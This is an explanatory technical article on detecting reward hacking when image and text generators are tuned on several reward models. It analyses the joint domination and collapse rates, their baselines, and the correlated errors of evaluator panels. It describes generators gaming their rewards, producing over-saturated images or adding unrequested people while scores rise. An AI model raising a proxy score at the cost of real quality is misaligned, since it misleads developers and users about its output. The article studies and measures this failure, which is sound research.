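# Measuring reward hacking and joint collapse across several reward signals without a ground truth for quality

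## Why quality is hard to measure when several rewards are optimised at once

Generative models turn a written prompt into an image or text. After a model has learned from a large collection of such material, developers usually train it further to bring its outputs closer to what people want. Nobody can rate millions of outputs by hand during a training run, so developers use a reward model, which is trained to give each output a score meant to predict how much people would like it. A score that developers optimise a model to raise is called a training reward. Many projects now raise several training rewards together, but for images and open-ended answers no test can establish whether the outputs got better, and the only measures practical at scale are more scores of the same kind.

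### Reward models and fine-tuning

One of the earliest reward models for images shows how people build them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had annotators rank between four and nine images made from the same prompt. The rankings for 8,878 prompts broke down into 136,892 pairs, each with a preferred image and a rejected one. For every pair, training minimised the loss

−log σ( f(T, x₁) − f(T, x₂) ),

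where T is the prompt, x₁ the preferred image, x₂ the rejected one, f the score and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred image scores far ahead and large when the order is wrong. This is the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person picks one image over the other.

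The loss depends only on the gap between scores for the same prompt. Adding the same amount to all of those scores would not change the loss, so a score has no fixed meaning on its own. This is one reason to compare an optimised model's output with that of the baseline, the same model before optimisation, on the same prompt.

Fine-tuning then raises the score. In reinforcement learning, the generator makes several outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high scorers more likely. Image generators can also be trained more directly, as Xu and colleagues did by tracing the score back through the reward model to the generator's parameters and adjusting them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a common form of the objective as the expected reward minus β times a penalty for drifting away from a reference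 model. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started, which limits how far training can go to raise the score.

### Quality without an answer key

In mathematics a program can compare the final answer with the right one, and in coding it can run tests. These rewards are also flawed. Wang and colleagues point out that a program that checks only the final answer also rewards a lucky guess with invented reasoning. But the developer can still measure whether the number of correct answers on new problems has gone up.

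There is no ground truth for the quality of medical advice or of an explanation of a research field, two of the examples in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). An open-ended request can have many good answers, and an answer can meet one part of the request and miss another. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty. A viewer judges an image on beauty, realism and fidelity to the prompt at once. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), who collected 798,090 human choices between images for *Human Preference Score v2*, note that a picture's attractiveness and its match to the prompt sometimes conflict.

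People also disagree. In the ImageReward project, two annotators agreed on about 65% of pairs. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, recorded which of two images users of a web app preferred, and asked other people to predict those choices. The predictors, who could not know what the user had hoped for when writing the prompt, scored 68.0% on a measure where random guessing scores 56.8%. So even human judgement is a noisy standard, and "quality" means something like an average over people and over several aspects of a picture.

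### What the common image rewards measure

Seven rewards come up repeatedly in this field:

- CLIP, from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), measures how closely an image matches its prompt, by turning each into a list of numbers and comparing the two lists; its training data were 400 million pairs of images and texts.
- ICT (Image-Contained-Text) measures how fully an image contains what the prompt asks for, without a deduction for extra detail.
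- HPS (Human Preference Score) predicts which image people will prefer for a given prompt, and its second version is CLIP with further training on Wu and colleagues' human choices.
- HP (High-Preference) measures how appealing people would find an image, from the picture alone.
- PickScore predicts the choices of the *Pick-a-Pic* users.
- ImageReward predicts the rankings of trained annotators, who also rated each image's match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness.
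- An object-detector reward, often one that uses a detector called Grounding DINO, measures whether the things the prompt names appear in the image.

*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ICT and HP because CLIP tends to give richly detailed images lower scores. The paper explains this with a rough but helpful model that splits the information in an image, I(v), into the part it shares with the prompt, I(v;t), and everything else, such as texture and atmosphere. The CLIP score then behaves roughly like I(v;t) / √(I(t)·I(v)), where I(t) is the information in the prompt. Once the image shows what the prompt describes, more detail mostly increases the denominator, so the score drops even though a viewer may well like the image better. Two rewards can therefore score the same image differently while both work correctly, because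 they measure different things.

### Weighted sums

The usual way to train on K rewards is to multiply each by a weight and add them up:

R(x) = w₁R₁(x) + w₂R₂(x) + … + w_K R_K(x).

The weights are supposed to express priorities, but in practice they give only rough control. One reason is that the rewards come on different scales. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the joint domination and joint collapse rates, the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo averages about 0.29 on HPS and 22.7 on PickScore. Many methods therefore rescale the rewards before adding them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rescales each reward separately within each group of outputs for a prompt, but still reports that a model often concentrates on whichever reward is easiest to raise, almost regardless of the weights.

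Overlap between rewards also distorts the total. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that positively correlated rewards strengthen each other's influence on it. Three rewards that all rise with vivid colour work much like one reward with triple the weight, whatever weights the developer set.

How a reward is combined with the others can matter as much as which reward it is. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two recent image generators and added detectors for faults seen in earlier runs, such as garbled lettering nobody asked for. When the detectors were added to the sum as one more term, the tuned FLUX.2-dev generator had a win rate of 52.6%, meaning an AI judge preferred its images to the baseline's on about that share of prompts. When a detected fault instead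 cancelled any positive preference score, the win rate was 63.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a training reward in ways that do not improve, or even lower, the quality it stands for. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator, Janus-Pro, to raise HPS. The score rose, but the pictures grew more vivid until they were over-saturated and unrealistic, and scores for placing the right objects in the right arrangement fell. HPS gives colourful images higher scores because people prefer them up to a point, and training pushed past that point. Hacking can also change what a picture contains. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes a generator, tuned on a later version of HPS, that was given a prompt for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. It added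 a person nobody had requested, and the image still scored highly.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a pair of reward functions as hackable if some change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. Here, one function is the proxy used in training and the other is the true objective. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the latter. The paper also shows the typical pattern, in which proxy and true reward rise together at first, then the true reward drops while the proxy keeps climbing. For images and open-ended text, nobody can plot the true reward to see when it starts to drop.

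### Why more rewards looked like a remedy

The cleaning robot also shows why adding rewards seemed promising. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no set of rooms can score higher on the proxy and be worth less to the owner. For images, the hope is that a garish picture that gains on HPS will lose on CLIP or on an object detector, so that garishness adds little to the total reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) states the same intuition for text, that evaluators with different weaknesses should be harder to exploit together than any one of them alone.

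But the proxy in the robot example can be hackable purely because of its weights, even when it includes every room. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but the proxy counts each as 1. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then scores 2 and cleaning only the kitchen scores 1, although the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two rooms together are worth only 2.5.

Experiments have only partly supported this hope. When Hong and colleagues combined HPS with an object-detector reward, the scores moved more steadily, but the pictures were still over-saturated. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* averaged the judgements of four language models, which made the reward curve smoother, but the generator still found answers that the evaluators collectively scored too highly. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) had already reported that groups of reward models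 reduce hacking without eliminating it, because their members make similar errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows mathematically that averaging cannot remove an error common to every evaluator. There is reason to expect such errors with images because ICT, HPS, HP and PickScore are all versions of CLIP with further training.

### What averages hide

Reports on training runs usually give the average change in each reward. Suppose one image gains 3 points on reward A and loses 1 on reward B, while another loses 1 on A and gains 3 on B. Both averages rise by 1 point, but neither image has improved on both rewards. Averaging over prompts can also hide a few ruined images among many small gains.

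Averaging across rewards is no safer. Ba and colleagues trained a generator on CLIP alone for 400 steps. CLIP rose by 7.3% and ICT by 6.2%, while HPS fell by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. The average of these four changes is a gain of about 1.6%, even though both human preference scores fell. They therefore proposed counting individual outputs. The joint domination rate (JDR) is the share of outputs that beat the baseline's output on every reward, and the joint collapse rate (JCR) is the share that lose on every reward.

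The word "collapse" needs some care, because the same literature also uses it for a training run that breaks down visibly. Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 of roughly 3,000 steps of their HPS run, since its metrics begin to collapse shortly afterwards. In a run with four rewards, Ba and colleagues saw over-saturated colour, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes at step 200, removed HPS and went back to step 100. Joint collapse, by contrast, is a fact about one output and its scores. An image that slips by a hair on every reward counts as a joint collapse even if no viewer could see the difference. A garish image that gains on HPS and loses on everything else does not count, however bad it looks, because one of its scores went up. (Liu and colleagues use "collapse" for something else again, the loss of information when different combinations of rewards produce the same training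 signal.)

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether counts of this kind track what people would say about the outputs. Theory can establish what cannot be learned from scores alone, however many there are. Controlled experiments treat a held-out evaluator, a reward model or AI judge that training did not use, as the ground truth. This makes hacking measurable, but the measurement is only as good as the evaluator. Human studies collect people's judgements directly, but only from particular raters on particular prompts. Tests of the evaluators check whether scores fall when outputs have known faults. Observation of released systems shows what happens in real use, where several causes are usually mixed together.

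## How the joint domination and joint collapse rates work

Both rates rest on Pareto dominance, an old way to compare options with several scores. One output dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. If each output scores higher than the other on some reward, neither dominates, so many pairs stay unranked.

Let Rᵢ be the list of K scores for the optimised model's output on prompt i, let Bᵢ be the same list for the baseline's output, and write Rᵢ ≻ Bᵢ when the optimised output dominates. Over N outputs, Ba and colleagues define

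JDR_K = (number of outputs with Rᵢ ≻ Bᵢ) / N

JCR_K = (number of outputs with Bᵢ ≻ Rᵢ) / N.

The remainder, 1 − JDR_K − JCR_K, is the share of outputs that have mixed outcomes or tie with the baseline on every reward. It deserves more attention than it gets, because it is at least 80% in all of Ba and colleagues' four-reward results.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer tunes an image generator and compares six of its images with the baseline's on rewards A, B and C. The table gives the change in each score.

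| Image | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +2 | +1 | domination |
| 2 | +4 | −1 | +1 | mixed |
| 3 | −1 | +4 | −1 | mixed |
| 4 | +3 | +3 | −1 | mixed |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −2 | collapse |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | +8 | mixed |
| Average | +1 | +1 | +1 | |

The average for every reward rises by one point, yet five of the six images lose on at least one reward. JDR₃ and JCR₃ are both 1/6, or about 17%, and the other four images (67%) are mixed. The average gain on C comes entirely from image 6, without which the average change would be −0.4.

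Dropping reward C makes image 4 a domination and image 6 a collapse, so both rates double to 33% although no image has changed. Dropping A instead leaves both rates at 17%. Ties aside, adding a reward can lower the two rates but never raise them, because each output must then fit the pattern on one more reward.

### The rates when nothing has changed

Interpreting a JDR of, say, 15% requires knowing what it would be if training had done nothing. If the optimised model and the baseline were the same model, and each made a new image for every prompt, the labels "optimised" and "baseline" would be arbitrary. Swapping them would turn every domination into a collapse, so JDR and JCR must be equal on average in this case, whatever the rewards are and however closely they are related.

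The level at which the two rates meet depends on the rewards. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) works out the case of independent objectives without ties. A given output has a 50% chance of winning on each reward, so it wins on all K with probability 2^−K. Both rates are therefore 25% for two rewards and 6.25% for four. Perfectly correlated rewards rank every pair of images the same way, so one image always dominates the other and both rates approach 50%.

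Real rewards mostly fall between these extremes. If the changes in the rewards follow a normal distribution, the question becomes how often several correlated normal variables are all positive at once. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, collect the known formulas. For two rewards with correlation ρ, the probability is

1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π.

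For K rewards with the same correlation ρ between every pair, it is the average of

Φ( Z·√(ρ/(1−ρ)) )^K,

where Z is a standard normal variable and Φ(z) is the probability that such a variable falls below z. At ρ = 0.5 the square root equals 1. Φ(Z) is then equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of its K-th power is 1/(K+1). Both JDR and JCR take the following values when nothing has changed:

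| Correlation between the changes | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 25% | 20% | 11.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A JDR₄ of 15% is more than twice the no-change value if the four rewards are independent, but below the no-change value if they correlate at 0.5. Conflicting rewards lower the no-change value, to 16.7% for two rewards with a correlation of −0.5. A JDR₂ therefore cannot be compared with a JDR₄ from the same model, and two JDR₄ values cannot be compared if they use different sets of rewards.

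With many rewards, dominance barely separates outputs. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this on artificial optimisation problems where they could list every possible solution. With two objectives, fewer than 5% of the solutions were undominated. The share was about half with seven objectives and over 99% with twenty.

The relevant correlation is between changes in the reward scores on the same prompt. Correlations between raw scores across many prompts can be misleading, because some prompts score well on every reward with any model. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) makes a similar point about AI benchmark scores, where differences in the models' overall quality can inflate the correlation between tests.

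A developer can avoid the problem by generating two sets of images from the baseline and computing the rates for one set against the other. This directly measures what the rates are when the model hasn't changed, without assuming anything about the distributions. Ba and colleagues' table comparing variants of their method could include these rates in the row for the untuned generator, but that row has only dashes there.

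It also helps to read the two rates together, because the gap JDR − JCR averages zero for an unchanged model, whatever K and the correlation are. If both rates go up, the changes may only have become more correlated, with as many images getting worse on every signal as getting better on every signal. A rise in JDR reported without JCR doesn't rule this out.

### What single win rates say about the joint rate

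Many papers report a win rate for each reward separately. These figures limit the joint rate without fixing it. Let a be the win rate on reward A and b the win rate on reward B. The outputs that fail to win on A make up a share 1 − a, and those that fail to win on B a share 1 − b. Even if no output is in both groups, together they cover only 2 − a − b of the total, so at least a + b − 1 must win on both. The joint rate also cannot exceed either win rate. Leaving ties aside,

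max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ JDR₂ ≤ min(a, b).

With K rewards, the joint domination rate is at least the sum of the win rates minus (K − 1), or zero if that is negative, and at most the smallest win rate. If two rewards both have win rates of 90%, JDR₂ is between 80% and 90%, which is a narrow enough range to be useful. But it could be anywhere from 0 to 50% if both win rates are 50%.

The win rates don't show how results on different signals overlap, which an example from another field illustrates. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents report numbers from company filings correctly, applying three checks to each reported number. It describes two hypothetical sets of 100 numbers in which two of these checks each have a 90% pass rate. In one set, the two checks fail on different numbers, so 80 numbers pass both. In the other, they fail on the same ten numbers, so 90 pass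 both. Because the pass rates are identical, telling the sets apart requires each number's results on both checks.

For two rewards without ties there is also an exact relation:

JDR₂ − JCR₂ = a + b − 1.

The sum a + b counts an output twice if it wins on both rewards and once if it wins on only one. Subtracting 1 removes one count for every output, which leaves the share of outputs that win on both minus the share that lose on both. The win rates therefore determine the gap between the joint rates, and JDR₂ adds only how often the wins coincide. With three or more rewards, the win rates no longer determine the gap.

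The lower limit can be used to check published figures. Ba and colleagues report that a generator trained on HP alone has win rates of 52.45% on ICT and 90.26% on HP. Its JDR₂ on those two rewards should therefore be at least 42.71%, but they report 36.15%. At least one of the three numbers is wrong, unless they were computed on different images or with different rules for ties.

### Where failures land

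Ba and colleagues argue that the two rates expose reward hacking. They write that when training artificially inflates one reward, the other rewards penalise the image, so the false gain does not raise JDR, and that JCR reveals collapse that averages hide. The argument about JDR holds as long as some other reward does fall, but the argument about JCR mostly fails.

Image 6 in the table above is the textbook case of reward hacking, with a large gain on one reward and a loss on the others. It is a mixed outcome, so JCR leaves it out. In fact, Ba and colleagues' own formal definition of hacking rules out a joint collapse in nearly every case. They call an image hacked if two things hold:

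- at least one of its rewards is higher than any acceptable image for that prompt could reach;
- people would judge its quality to be below that of every acceptable image.

If the baseline's image is acceptable, the hacked image scores higher than it on the inflated reward. When that reward is one of the K, the baseline's image scores lower on at least one of them and so cannot dominate the hacked image. JCR therefore excludes every such hacked image.

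JCR counts cases of damage without any gain. Training may have failed to raise even its own target on some prompts while making the images worse, or the optimised model may have produced an unlucky sample. Both are worth knowing about, but a low JCR is not evidence that hacking is rare. Computing JCR over held-out evaluators alone would make it more useful for detecting hacking, because an inflated training reward could no longer keep a bad image out of the count.

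The mixed group includes very different kinds of outputs. Image 4 gained 3 points on two rewards and lost 1 on the third, which many developers would accept. A detailed image that people prefer may also fall into this group just because CLIP tends to give such images lower scores. A fuller report would give the share of outputs that win on none of the rewards, on one, on two and so on up to K. JDR and JCR are only the two ends of that distribution. If many outputs won only on the reward used in training, that would be a clear warning of reward hacking.

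An output that scores higher on every reward counts as a domination even if it is no better. If all K rewards increase with vivid colour, an over-saturated image adds to JDR just as a better image would. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that no analysis of the scores alone can expose an error that all the evaluators share. The rates also miss flaws that none of the rewards measure. Both rates compare outputs one prompt at a time, so a generator can start giving every image the same composition without doing worse on either.

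### Good outputs that do not count

Requiring a win on every reward also excludes many outputs that really are better. Pollanen analyses the same rule in software release, where a candidate model must pass every automated test before it ships. If each test wrongly fails a good candidate 5% of the time and the errors are independent, 66% of good candidates pass eight tests and 36% pass twenty. The share tends to zero as the number of tests grows.

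Image rewards are wrong far more often than that. On pairs of images where human preferences were available, Ba and colleagues found that CLIP picked the preferred image 60.3% of the time, HPS 72.9%, ICT 87.6% and HP 88.5%. If people preferred the optimised model's image on every prompt, and the same accuracies applied with independent errors, JDR₄ would be the product of the four figures, about 34%. Even with the most favourable overlap between errors, it could not exceed CLIP's 60.3%. A JDR₄ as low as 34% could therefore come from a model that improved every image.

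Correlation between the evaluators makes both good and flawed candidates more likely to pass every test. In Pollanen's calculations, each test also passes a flawed candidate 30% of the time. With twenty independent tests, the chance that a flawed candidate passes all of them is about 1 in 29 billion. A moderate correlation of 0.3 raises that chance to about 1 in 1,100, and raises the share of good candidates that pass from 36% to 56%. Similar rewards would likewise raise JDR by letting in more good outputs and far more bad ones.

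Pollanen also considers a looser rule that requires 15 passes out of 20 tests. In a pool with 100 flawed candidates for every good one, this rule keeps almost all the good candidates if the tests are independent, and over 99% of those released are good. But if the tests have a correlation of 0.3, no rule based on the number of passes reaches 99% with 20 tests, not even one that requires all 20. Anyone who replaced JDR with "wins on at least three of four rewards" would face the same trade-off.

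### The size of a change, and ties

Dominance uses only the order of two scores, not the distance between them, so nobody has to put the rewards on a common scale first. But a trivial gain then counts as much as a large one. Ba and colleagues generated 50 images for each of three prompts partway through training. The standard deviation of the ICT scores was between 0.06 and 0.09, while that of the HP scores was below 0.001, around an average of 0.78. A difference in the fourth decimal place of HP can therefore decide whether an image dominates. Requiring a minimum margin on each reward would help, but the result would depend on the margins chosen.

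Exact ties are rare when scores have many decimal places, but common when an object detector counts objects or an AI judge gives marks out of five. Under the formula, an output that gains on one reward and ties on all the others counts as a domination. Ba and colleagues' description in words, that the output outperforms the baseline on all rewards at once, would exclude it, so the two definitions can give different rates when ties are common.

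The formula and the stricter reading can give very different rates. If a model is compared with itself on two independent pass/fail rewards that each pass half of all images, each reward has a 1/4 chance of a gain, a 1/4 chance of a loss and a 1/2 chance of a tie. The formula then gives a JDR₂ of (3/4)² − (1/2)² = 31%, while the stricter reading gives (1/4)² = 6%. Without ties, both would give 25%.

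### The baseline and the random seed

Both rates are relative to a baseline, so a weak baseline makes any method look good. They also don't rank two tuned models against each other. Two models could each have a joint domination rate of 20% against the same baseline, but on entirely different prompts. Determining which is better on these rewards requires comparing their outputs directly.

Random variation between images is a less obvious problem. Image generators of this kind start from random noise, which is determined by a number called the seed. Two versions of a model often produce similar compositions from the same seed, so comparing those images mostly shows what training changed. Using different seeds adds differences that are due to chance.

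The same training effect can produce very different JDR₂ values depending on whether the compared images share seeds. Suppose training adds 0.1 to both of two independent rewards on every image, and each score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1. With shared seeds, every image gains on both rewards, so JDR₂ is 100%. With different seeds, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the win rate on each reward is only 53% and JDR₂ is 28%, barely above the no-change value of 25%. Ba and colleagues say they used identical seeds for their plots of the best reward combinations, but don't say whether they did so for the joint rates.

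Both shared and fresh seeds are valid choices. Shared seeds reveal small, consistent shifts, while fresh seeds are closer to what a user experiences when asking each model for one picture. Results from the two methods cannot go in the same table. With shared seeds, the no-change value is zero for both rates, because a model compared with itself ties on every signal.

### Sampling error

Each rate is a proportion, so its standard error is roughly √(p(1−p)/N), where p is the rate and N is the number of images. For a JDR of 6.25% on 300 images, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of nearly ±3 points. Small JCR values are the most sensitive to a few images. On 1,000 images, a difference of 0.2 points between two methods is only two images.

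The simple formula is unreliable for rates near zero, and at exactly zero it gives an interval of no width. The Wilson interval, which Zhu and colleagues use for their pass rates, works better there. If none of 300 images is a joint collapse, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 1.3%. In the worked example, where one of six images is a domination, it runs from 3% to 56%.

These intervals assume that the outputs are independent, and several images made from one prompt are not. Zhu and colleagues had the same problem with numbers that came from the same question, so they also resampled whole questions at random and recomputed the rate each time, a method called the bootstrap. For one agent, the interval around a pass rate of 81.8% widened from 77.8–85.2% to 75.9–87.3%. For images, the equivalent is to resample whole prompts.

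We can also test whether a model has improved on the baseline by excluding mixed outcomes and comparing the number of dominations with the number of collapses. If the model is no different from the baseline, each remaining output is equally likely to be either one, whatever the correlation between the rewards. The probability of a split at least as uneven as forty dominations to twenty collapses, in either direction, would then be about 1%. This test only shows whether the scores improved.

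### Averages, win rates and hypervolume

Average scores show how large the changes are, which the joint rates do not. In the worked example, neither JDR₃ nor JCR₃ shows that one image gained 8 points on C. Win rates for single rewards do not show the size of the changes or which ones occur together, but they do show which reward is responsible for a low JDR. All of these figures come from the same scores, so there is little reason not to report them side by side.

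Hypervolume, a standard measure in multi-objective optimisation, treats each output as a point whose coordinates are its rewards. It measures the size of the region of reward space, down to a chosen reference point, that at least one output in the set matches or beats on every reward. With two rewards, hypervolume is an area. Outputs scoring (3, 1) and (1, 3), with the reference point at (0, 0), cover an area of 5. Adding an output at (2, 2), which neither of the others dominates, increases the area to 6.

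Unlike the joint rates, hypervolume reflects the size of the gains and increases when the outputs offer a wider range of good compromises. However, it depends on the scale of each reward and on the reference point, and one hugely inflated score can increase it. Failures don't lower it, because an output that another one dominates has no effect on hypervolume. A generator could ruin half its images for a prompt and keep the same hypervolume, provided its best images stayed as good.

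## What theory says evaluator scores alone can reveal

JDR, JCR, win rates and hypervolume are all computed from evaluator scores, so they can't contain more information about quality than the scores do. A simple model in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, by Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab, lets us work out fairly precisely how much information that is.

### A model of scores and errors

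Suppose J evaluators score outputs on a common scale. For prompt x and output a, evaluator j gives the score

r_j(x, a) = q(x, a) + b_j(x) + e_j(x, a).

Here q is the quality of the output, and b_j is a prompt offset. For instance, an evaluator might score every picture of a dog too high. The offset is the same for all outputs made from one prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them, as JDR and JCR do. The remaining error, e_j, depends on the output itself. For each prompt, these errors average zero across the outputs under study, because the offset includes any constant part.

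A shared error appears in several of the e_j at once. For example, if vivid colour raises every score by more than it improves the picture, each evaluator's error e_j on a vivid picture is positive.

The model treats all the evaluators as imperfect measures of one thing. This assumption fits image rewards poorly because they measure different aspects of a picture. Their e_j also contains the legitimate difference between what the evaluator measures and overall quality. The argument below holds in either case.

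### The identification limit

Afrin and Shihab's proof that scores alone cannot expose a shared error takes four steps:

1. Take any function h(x, a) that assigns a number to each output and averages zero for each prompt.
2. Add it to quality, so that the new quality is q + h.
3. Subtract it from every evaluator's error, so that the new errors are e_j − h.
4. Add up the new terms. The two h's cancel, and every score is what it was before.

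The two versions of the world differ in which outputs are good but produce identical scores, so any statistic computed from the scores is the same in both.

Suppose three evaluators give the baseline's image 5, 5 and 5, and the tuned model's image 6, 7 and 6. Quality may have risen by 1, with the second evaluator overrating the new image by 1 point. Or quality may have fallen by 1, with the evaluators overrating the new image by 2, 3 and 2 points.

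This applies to the joint rates even when they are 100%. Suppose JDR is 100%, and let h be −c for each tuned output and +c for each baseline output, so that h averages zero if there are equally many of both. If c is large enough, every tuned output is worse than its baseline counterpart, but the scores and JDR are unchanged. Likewise, JCR can be 100% even if quality improved on every prompt. Adding prompts or evaluators would not help, because h can be subtracted from any number of errors.

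These arguments don't show that a large c is likely, but any reason to think it unlikely has to come from outside the scores. For example, Ba and colleagues used human preferences to find that HP usually picked the preferred image. But training may produce kinds of images that their test did not include, and HP's accuracy on the test puts no firm limit on c for those images.

### Why a gap between scores and quality is almost always possible

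The identification limit leaves open whether scores can rise while quality falls. Skalse and colleagues show that this is nearly always possible. When a model may choose among all probabilistic behaviours, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank every behaviour identically or one is constant.

The theorem holds because expected reward is a sum of how often the model does each thing, weighted by the reward for doing it. Each reward function therefore has one direction of change in behaviour along which its expected reward rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in behaviour raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. A weighted sum of K rewards is itself a single reward function, so the theorem covers it too.

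Requiring that no reward's average fall guarantees that quality won't fall only if quality equals a sum of the K rewards with non-negative weights, plus a constant. Otherwise, by Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, some change in behaviour lowers quality without lowering the average of any reward.

These results show that a harmful change exists, but training may never reach it or may lose very little by it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. They also show that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist when the model can choose from only a finite list of behaviours, as the cleaning robot does with its sets of rooms.

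### Disagreement shows only what evaluators do not share

A natural way to look for trouble is to check where the evaluators disagree. Let R be the average of the J scores for an output. Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement as the average squared distance from it,

D = (1/J) Σ (r_j − R)².

Subtracting R removes everything the scores have in common. Quality drops out, and so does any shared error. Suppose each error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u_j, all independent of each other, and leave the prompt offsets aside. Then

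expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

The shared part is missing from the first line and appears in full in the second. Suppose two panels each have four evaluators, and each evaluator's error has a variance of 1. In one panel, 0.9 of that variance is shared, so the expected disagreement is only 0.075, but the error of the panel's average has a variance of 0.925. In the other panel, nothing is shared. Its expected disagreement is 0.75, ten times as high, which makes it look far less reliable, but its average is more accurate, with an error variance of 0.25.

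The share of mixed outcomes also measures disagreement, so it has the same limitation. It can fall just because training has moved the generator towards features that all K rewards overrate.

### How many evaluators a panel is worth

Averaging is supposed to cancel errors, and the correlation between errors determines how well it does so. Let each error have variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two evaluators. The variance of the average is the sum of all J variances and all J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

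Var = (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) / J² = σ² (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J.

With independent errors it would be σ²/J. The effective number of evaluators is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Four evaluators with ρ = 0.5 are worth 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent ones. Adding more of the same kind helps very little, because J_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ = 2. The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it in 1965 for samples of people who resemble their neighbours.

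The formula uses the correlation between evaluators' errors. The correlation between their raw scores can't replace it, because tracking quality also makes good evaluators' scores correlate. Estimating J_eff therefore requires quality labels, and the published figures come from tasks that have them.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test used 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people, and counted the majority label as correct. The nine models were worth 2.18 independent ones. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. A simulation in which the models kept their individual error rates but erred independently predicted about 94%. On the 319 items where all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of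 the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, since Kohli deliberately included items on which people were split. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67. For comparison, Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth 5.8 on the full set, assuming they are interchangeable.

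Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two answers and checked their choices against trusted labels. The main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompt styles each, but was worth 3.51 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right far more often, about 92% of the time on average, but made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

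| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Kohli, choice between two answers | 9 | 0.44 | 1.99 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight | 10 | 0.21 | 3.51 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading and open-weight mixed | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 |

Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem in either case. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the mean correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

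A higher effective number does not guarantee better verdicts either. On the same 400 pairs of answers, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the majority vote of the three leading models, whose effective number was only 1.41, was right 93.3% of the time. J_eff measures how much averaging reduces the variance of the error, but not how large each judge's error was before averaging.

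An average correlation can also hide a cluster of judges that fail together. Hossain and colleagues reversed the trusted labels on up to 20% of pairs. They chose pairs where judges strongly biased towards one answer position had picked the answer that the new label marked as wrong. Measured against the new labels, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Yet even when at least three quarters of the judges agreed, the majority was right only 79% of the time. The setup is artificial, but image rewards could well contain such a cluster, since many of them started as CLIP.

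All these figures are for language models judging text, so they can't be applied directly to image rewards. Afrin and Shihab tested reward models instead, and found that four of them, from three model families, were worth about 1.5 independent ones. But they measured the errors against another reward model, and noise in that reference makes the panel's errors look more correlated than they are, as explained below.

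### Picking the best of n amplifies shared error

Scoring errors do more harm when outputs are selected by their scores. The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, in which a generator makes n candidates for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest average score. The winner tends to be good but also overrated, because an overrated candidate is more likely to win.

Let z be the error of the average score. If candidate w wins and candidate g is really the best, then q_w + z_w is at least q_g + z_g, so

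q_g − q_w ≤ z_w − z_g.

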